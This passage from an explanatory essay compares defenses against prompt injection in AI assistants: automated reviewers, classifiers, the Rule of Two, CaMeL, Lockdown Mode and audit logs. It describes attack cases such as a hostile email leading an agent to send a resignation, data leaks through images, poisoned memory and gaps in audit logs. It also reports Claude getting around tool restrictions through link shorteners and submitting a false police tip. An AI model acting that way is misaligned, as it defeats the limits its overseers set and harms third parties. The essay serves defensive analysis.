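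Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, which could change the comparison. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions.

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. He would like independent confirmation of the injection results. He worries about harmful software packages whose installation instructions look legitimate, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an assistant from following them.

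His more basic objection is that checks that rely on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", a phrase the security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes from an earlier post. Unlike a file permission, a classifier may allow something today that it blocked yesterday.

### Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Its methods for preventing and detecting injections are mostly probabilistic. One of them, Spotlighting, marks or encodes outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions. Another, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it detects an attack, the application has to block the text or take some other precaution.

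Microsoft describes prompt injection as an "inherent risk" of current language models. It does not rely on blocking every attack, but also tries to limit the damage, for example by closing known routes for data theft. After an outside researcher reported a leak through images, Microsoft said it had also looked for variants of the problem, but one of the ReLeak attacks later used an image again.

Microsoft's undated guidance, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, tells developers to assume that some attacks will succeed. It recommends further checks, such as watching for an assistant that departs from its planned steps, but acknowledges that these may block legitimate actions. It calls the user "the last line of defense" for risky actions. Microsoft falls back on people because automated checks miss too many attacks, although Anthropic adopted an automated reviewer largely because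 people approve too much. Both weaknesses are real, so there is little reason to expect either safeguard to make up for the other's failures.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar layers for Gemini. Classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions when a user asks about them. Depending on what they find, Gemini leaves out the harmful item or withholds its whole answer. Other layers remove suspicious links, block outside images, ask the user to confirm some actions, and remind the model to keep to the user's task.

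Gemini can also notify the user that it has blocked something. In the Friday case, the notification would at least show the employee that a hostile item existed, which none of the tested approval requests would have done. She would get no notification about an email that the classifiers missed.

Google wrote that, because of how it handles images, EchoLeak's method did not apply to the Gemini app or to Gemini in Workspace, its office software. In the same month, Noma reported GeminiJack, which leaked data through an image in Gemini Enterprise. A protection in one product is therefore weak evidence that another product from the same company is protected.

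In April 2026, Gavish described how Google keeps these defenses up to date. Staff, automated tools and outside researchers look for new attacks, and software generates variations on each one. Google uses some of the variations to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. Gavish reports a 75% increase in the production of these variations and says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often. Gavish gives no success rate or miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection has improved.

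OpenAI has trained a model to attack its own browsing agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the model revises the injection in response. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks. But OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and still advises users to review confirmation requests carefully.

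OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and sites it can reach, and asks permission when it needs to go outside. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers those requests. That agent receives the planned action and recent context. The context may help it work out why Codex proposed the action, but could also expose it to hostile text.

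Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that with automated review, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. On artificial test cases, the automated reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of injection attacks. The injection figure covers three types of attack. It rises to 9.8% when deletion and data tampering are included, although many of those misses were arguably too minor to matter.

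These figures can't be compared directly with Trajectory Labs' 5.83%, though they look much better, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI tested whether the reviewer rejected dangerous requests sent to it, while Trajectory Labs counted attacks that succeeded against the whole product. An attack that succeeds inside the sandbox never reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They add that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

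### Attackers who adapt

A detector that stops every attack in a test may have learned only to recognize the attacks in that test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When attackers could adjust to each defense after every failure, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defenses.

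In a standard test, fixed attacks on spotlighting and a similar method had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and tested each defense separately, while Microsoft combines several. Their results therefore don't mean that 95% of hostile emails would get past Microsoft's defenses. An attacker usually can't watch the employee's assistant respond, but can subscribe to the same product, fill a mailbox with harmless messages and practice until an attack works.

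The finding weakens the conclusions we can draw from the August tests. Apollo's second round checked whether the improved classifier caught existing attacks, and Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on another model. Both are useful tests of whether a defense generalizes, but they don't show how auto mode would perform against someone who had spent weeks trying to defeat it.

Public competitions come closer to that. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successful attacks increased roughly in step with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The organizers have repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the developer of Beam, is also helping to fund a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on finished agent products. Such a contest could provide much of the independent evidence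 Willison wants.

### Whether detection has a limit

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even better training can't produce a detector that reliably stops some attacks. Like Chang and colleagues, they point out that the same sentence can be legitimate in one case and an attack in another. For example, an email might say that the head of department has approved a refund. The assistant should take this into account only if it is true.

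They express this as a trade-off between two errors. Imagine a real email and a fraudulent one that look identical to the assistant, even after it has checked everything it can. Let *p* be the probability that it acts on such an email. It must be the same for both, because the assistant can't tell them apart. Then:

- if the claim is true, the assistant wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p*
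- if the claim is false, it carries out the attack with probability *p*

The share of attacks that succeed and the share of legitimate requests the assistant refuses always add up to 1, so making the assistant stricter lowers the first only by raising the second by the same amount.

The argument is sound, but it applies only where such identical pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their proof doesn't show how common these pairs are, and that defenses aren't futile. An assistant could tell many pairs apart by verifying the sender's identity, checking the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to keep finding claims that none of these methods covers.

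Their experiments suggest that this is already a practical problem. They gave two of Meta's injection detectors 8,400 business emails, half of which contained a clause claiming authority that the user hadn't granted. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating the two kinds of email, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. In another experiment, an AI attacker repeatedly rewrote emails to get an assistant to send a message its user hadn't authorized. The rewritten emails eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals.

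The assistant in that experiment had no separate reviewer for its actions. A reviewer like Anthropic's would not have seen the persuasive email, and might well have flagged the assistant for sending a message when it had been told only to summarize. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on an input check than against checking actions. But if the user had given the assistant general permission to answer her mail, an action check would have had little basis for flagging the message.

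The false deadline is even harder to catch. Suppliers do change deadlines by email, so the employee would want a genuine change in her summary. A detector given only the stranger's message could not verify the new deadline, and the assistant would take no action that a reviewer could block.

### How vendors answer

Anthropic says its layers of defense reinforce each other against adaptive attackers. An attack has to get past the probe, get the model to follow it, and produce an action that is allowed by a classifier that has never received the hostile text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe misses 20% of attacks, the model follows 5% of those, and the classifier allows 10% of the resulting actions. If the three failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand succeeds (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001).

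Multiplying the three failure rates is valid only if the failures are unrelated. A careful attacker would try to write a message that looks like normal business at every stage. If that raised the rates to 80%, 60% and 70%, about a third of attacks would succeed. Keeping hostile text away from the classifier should make this harder, which is a good reason for the design. But a test with attackers who adapt to all the layers at once would be more convincing than the arithmetic.

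OpenAI and Google rely more on speed. They can discover attacks privately and retrain their systems before criminals find the same methods. OpenAI's attacking model has an added advantage because it has access to the agent's hidden reasoning. This approach could make attacks expensive enough to deter most criminals, even if some attacks remain possible. The aim is plausible and resembles how email providers deal with spam, but without published miss rates, customers have to trust the companies' word on their progress.

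Vendors also point out that many programmers had turned approvals off altogether, and that the testers who did review a dangerous command usually approved it. An automated reviewer that misses 7% or even 17% is a large improvement on that. The comparison is reasonable for programming, but it can't yet be extended to office email.

### Human oversight or a safeguard that people configure

OpenAI's documentation for Codex calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the setting doesn't by itself let the agent reach any new files or sites. But the swap replaces a person with a model, so the new reviewer's decisions are not human oversight under Sterz and colleagues' definition, which requires supervision by at least one person. Trębacz and colleagues make this plain in their paper's title, which refers to the absence of "synchronous human oversight".

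Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude as making permission decisions "on your behalf", which suggests the user has delegated them. Some users clearly have, after thinking about which decisions to leave to a classifier and which to keep. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns it off when he works on live systems, because "you’re still responsible for what happens".

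A clear rule from the user can reduce unapproved actions, but it doesn't always prevent them. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had stated that outside communication needed her approval, GPT-5.4 never sent it and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases.

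A default setting is different, because the user may never have chosen it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Administrators and users can change this, but someone who never opens the settings relies on a safeguard whose rules Anthropic wrote.

That doesn't make automated review a worse safeguard. Anthropic researchers quoted by Resilient Cyber argue that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They would prefer to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. That is a better question than whether somebody clicked a button, but when review is automated, people are less able to monitor and intervene than it may seem.

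In an example based on its internal use, OpenAI follows 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720. It rejects the other seven. Codex finds another way to proceed in four of those cases, so only three reach the user, all of which the reviewer has already recognized as a problem. Any dangerous action that the reviewer missed would be among the 713 it approved, and the user would not be asked about it.

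## Which protections work when nobody is paying attention?

Unlike an automated reviewer, a restriction on what an assistant can do doesn't have to recognize a dangerous action to block it. If an assistant has no way to send email, a hostile instruction to forward a contract fails even if the model follows it and nobody is watching. But someone has to choose the restriction beforehand, and it also blocks useful work that requires sending email. When a restriction fails or doesn't cover the case, people can only find the harm afterwards and undo as much of it as possible.

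### Giving up one ability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

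The last property is broader than the trifecta's, which covers only sending data out. Under Meta's rule, deleting a file counts too. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant much like the employee's. Suppose she asks hers to summarize her week and email the summary to her manager. The developer could make it safe by removing any one of the properties:

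- **Untrustworthy input.** The assistant reads only mail from senders she trusts, so the stranger's email never reaches the model. She also gets no news from new suppliers, and an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account still gets through.
- **Private data.** The assistant works in a test environment without her real mail. This is very safe, but it can't tell her anything about her week.
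- **Outside communication.** The assistant reads everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Restricting outside communication is the only option that gives her the summary she wants. If the product allows messages only to her manager, a hostile instruction can't make the assistant email a contract to a stranger, even when nobody is watching. If the product instead relies on someone checking the draft, that check is another approval request, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

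The developer also has to account for every way data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to send data out of Copilot, which until then might have looked like an assistant that could only read mail and answer questions. The travel assistant in Meta's example blocks this kind of route by opening only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has built itself.

The rule applies to one session at a time and assumes that each new session starts with an empty context. That assumption fails if the assistant has long-term memory. In the CoSnitch attack on Copilot Personal, hostile instructions stayed in memory and affected later conversations. A developer who relies on fresh sessions would also have to keep untrusted text out of the memory.

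Meta also expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as background tasks where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. A scheduled summary that can go only to the manager would fit the rule, but an agent that uses the employee's files to answer strangers' email overnight would not.

The rule doesn't cover false information in the assistant's answer, which Meta counts among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. It is less serious than the theft of a whole mailbox, but the company could still lose a contract because of the false deadline.

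### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, controls individual pieces of data instead of whole sessions. An assistant can therefore keep all three abilities. The design uses two models, with ordinary software between them. It would handle the employee's request like this:

1. A planning model receives her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the week's emails, has them summarized and sends the result to her manager.
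2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the emails. The planning model never reads them.
3. Another model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can return text but can't search, save or send anything.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may receive it. Anything made from that data, including the summary, inherits the labels.
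5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow the step, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward a contract. The instruction may completely fool the model that reads the email, but that model can't forward anything. The program has no step for forwarding contracts either, because the planning model wrote it without access to the email.

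The labels help when the plan needs a detail from an untrusted source. If the employee asks the assistant to send a report to the address in a supplier's email, the address carries a label naming that email. A policy could then require her approval, and the request could show her where the address came from, which few approval requests do now.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox allows email at all, an injected instruction can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL adds a check on where the data in the message came from. Since it doesn't alter the model, a company can use it with a model it can't retrain.

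The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. According to the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The tests used models from early 2025, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

Some of that loss is hard to avoid. If the manager emails a list of five jobs and the employee asks her assistant to do them, a plan based only on her request can't include the jobs.

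Someone also has to write the policies, and a cautious policy can forbid too much. Suppose the Friday summary draws on 60 emails, and information from an email may go only to the people who were on it. If *R*₁ is the set of people on the first email, *R*₂ the set on the second, and so on, then

people who may receive the summary = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*₆₀

The symbol ∩ means a person must be in every set. Probably only the employee was on all 60 emails, so sending the summary to her manager breaks the policy every Friday. If the product asks her each time, she will soon approve out of habit. The company could make an exception for her manager, but then anything in her mailbox could reach the manager without a check.

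Even a well-written policy would probably not block the false deadline, because CaMeL restricts where information can go but cannot check whether a supplier's deadline is true.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also questions how strong CaMeL's guarantees are. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a general-purpose language with features that make programs hard to analyze before they run. Languages built to track information, such as FlowCaml, can enforce rules about where information can go before the program starts. This criticism applies more to the implementation than to the idea, and a later version could use a stricter language.

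### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can already turn on a simpler restriction called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for highly security-conscious users, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* later described it as available on all plans, though availability depends on the account and the administrator's settings. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*.

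| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers, and ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, a workspace inside ChatGPT | The user can't give it network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
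| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode would have blocked the ShadowLeak attack, in which Deep Research opened an attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the mode limits browsing to saved pages, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI’s controlled network". It also says the mode disables tools "deterministically", which means an attacker can't persuade the model to use them.

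In Canvas, the mode prevents the user from approving network access. This may reduce human control, but it also removes a request that she might have approved without thinking.

Hostile text can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI warns that an injected instruction in a saved page or an uploaded file could make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data won't leak, because connected apps, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques still pose a risk.

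On a personal account, the employee might not get her Friday summary, because the mode blocks live access to outside services when this conflicts with its protections. In a company's managed workspace, the administrator decides which apps to leave on. If Gmail stays on, ChatGPT can summarize her week, but it can also read the stranger's email.

OpenAI advises administrators to let an app make changes only if they are confident that the effects will be visible only to people they trust. This test is sensible but demanding, because an administrator would have to know, for example, whether a calendar entry also sends an invitation to someone outside the company.

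People with personal and small-business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. Without this option, many would probably turn the mode off permanently the first time it got in their way. But they are most likely to use the option when they need the live web, where they may also encounter text written by strangers.

### When a restriction doesn't hold

A restriction protects people only if the product enforces it. Copilot's environment for running code was supposed to have no network access, so an administrator following the Rule of Two could reasonably have treated it as unable to communicate. Cato's researchers got past the block in one of the ReLeak attacks, and Microsoft rated the flaw critical, as Faisal reports.

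A customer could have tested the block, as Cato did, but few would think to test something Microsoft had documented. The vendor is better placed to do this, and could try to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox before every release.

A flaw in a sandbox is still easier to deal with than a model that treats text in an email as instructions, because once Microsoft has properly closed a gap in the network block, it stays closed however an attacker words the email.

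An assistant can also get around a restriction without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude looks for another way when it can't complete a task as instructed. Developers should therefore test restrictions against an assistant that is trying hard to finish its job, as well as against hostile text.

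### Gaps in the logs

If a restriction fails, an investigator needs to find out what the assistant read and did. Microsoft logs employees' interactions with Copilot, including the files it opens for them. Since late 2025, it has also logged administrators' actions on Copilot agents by default, such as deploying an agent or changing its settings, according to a Microsoft notice (2025). OpenAI's Lockdown Mode doesn't by itself change which activity records OpenAI gives companies.

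These records are useful only if they are complete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a serious gap in Copilot's audit log, which should record when Copilot opens a file on a user's behalf to summarize it. In July 2025, Zack Korman found that a simple request about the form of the answer could make Copilot summarize a file without leaving that record. He came across the flaw while testing software that Pistachio was developing.

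Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw important but gave it no CVE number, and on 14 August it told Korman that it didn't plan to inform customers. It said they didn't need to do anything because the fix would reach them automatically. That reasoning is weaker for a log than for a flaw that stops mattering once it is fixed, because the fix doesn't restore the missing entries. A company investigating a leak from May 2025 would still want to know that its records from that month might be incomplete.

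Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the problem more narrowly, as missing details in the records of Copilot's use of SharePoint files. Korman, whose company sells security monitoring, believes most customers' logs are probably wrong, but he didn't measure how often the gap occurred. Still, the log was not reliable proof that nobody had opened a file.

Korman was worried about a dishonest employee hiding what they had read. Nobody has shown that a hostile email could produce the same gap, but if the model was already following an attacker's instructions, they could presumably have included this request.

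Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August and September 2025, Copilot Studio didn't log four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off a record of its conversations. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous outsiders without leaving a trace of the change or of what the outsiders asked.

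Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, and Datadog confirmed the fix. In November, changes to login requirements and conversation records were again missing from the log at least some of the time. The logging of these changes was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but it published a detailed timeline that includes Microsoft's replies. Its experience suggests companies should keep testing their logs, for example by making a harmless change every month and checking that it appears.

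### Eleven weeks to find a false tip

Even a complete log helps only once someone looks at it. Anthropic's October report describes a case that shows how long that can take. An automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip through the site's form. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site gave no description of the killer.

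According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, 81 days after Claude submitted it. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The case is evidence about how long an assistant's mistake can go unnoticed. It isn't evidence about prompt injection, because no outside attacker was involved. Anthropic built the model and ran the test, so it had much better access to the records than most customers would have. An ordinary office with fewer specialists could easily take longer to find a similar mistake.

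In other ways, an office makes problems easier to notice. If the employee's assistant sent a strange email to a supplier, the supplier might reply the same afternoon. In Philadelphia the form went to a spam folder, which prevented harm but also meant that nobody complained. One case can't establish a typical delay, but actions that affect nobody who knows the user are probably among the slowest to be discovered. Data leaks are usually of this kind, since only the attacker receives anything.

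The case also shows how a list of restrictions can leave something out. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, to open or sign in to accounts, to give out personal details or to send anything that could do damage. But the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Adding that rule might not have been enough, since Fortune mentions another case in which Claude submitted forms on a government site instead of stopping beforehand. A test environment that blocked form submissions would have been more reliable than an instruction to the model.

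Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but the impact was minimal because of the spam filter.

### What can be undone

How much a delay matters depends on whether someone can still reverse the action.

| What happened | What people can do later | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote a draft | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody has sent it |
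| It changed or deleted a file | Restore an earlier version, if the company still has one | Decisions based on the wrong version |
| It saved a hostile instruction in its memory | Delete the entry | Answers the instruction has already affected |
| It put a false deadline in a summary | Send a correction | Whatever the manager did in the meantime |
| It leaked a password | Change the password | Anything the attacker has already opened |
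| It leaked a contract | Warn the people affected | The attacker's copy |

Even reversible actions can usually be undone only for a limited time. Suppose the employee's company keeps deleted files for 30 days. The IT department can restore a missing file if she notices after a week, but not if she notices after 81 days, as in Philadelphia.

Even a quick response is usually too late to stop a data leak. In the ReLeak attack that used a saved file, the data left within minutes. Investigating every alert within an hour would be excellent for a security team, but too slow to stop that attack.

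A developer can make some actions easier to reverse. An assistant could save its messages as drafts, or hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. A draft is safe until someone sends it. The delay helps only if someone looks at the message in that time, so on its own it does little for a task that runs at night. It also can't help when data leaves through an image or a background process that nobody thought of as sending.

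The false deadline is easier to reverse than a leak, but harder to detect. The employee could correct it with a short email if she found out in time, but she would probably find out only when the supplier complained or when the real deadline had passed.

### The decisions that remain

These protections still depend on people, but on decisions they make before or after the assistant acts.

The first decision is what the assistant can access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. It advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. To write the Friday summary, the assistant needs to read a week's mail. It doesn't need access to the employee's saved contracts or the right to email strangers, although she has both.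 If an administrator removes these permissions from the assistant, a hostile email could achieve less on every later Friday, including when the employee is tired.

Someone must choose the restrictions and decide who can relax them. In a managed ChatGPT workspace, a Lockdown Mode role overrides other roles that would allow a function, and only a workspace owner can restore access, by removing the person from the role. Limiting who can relax restrictions matters because logs can miss the change. Copilot Studio's log had missing entries, so an editor could have removed an agent's login requirement without a reviewer seeing the change in the log.

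People can make these decisions calmly, with time to ask a colleague. But a bad decision affects everyone who uses the assistant, and they may never learn that someone made it. Administrators also depend on what vendors tell them. They had no reason to keep other records if they didn't know about the gap in Copilot's audit log, or to turn off Copilot's code environment if they trusted its documentation.

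The last decision is to cut off access. Bot Mutiny reports that after finding the unintended actions, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This protects outside websites even if the monitoring never improves. Anthropic could do this because an evaluation can wait or run on saved pages. A company whose staff rely on an assistant to handle their email would find it much harder to switch the assistant off, especially if the only evidence of a problem were one strange log entry.
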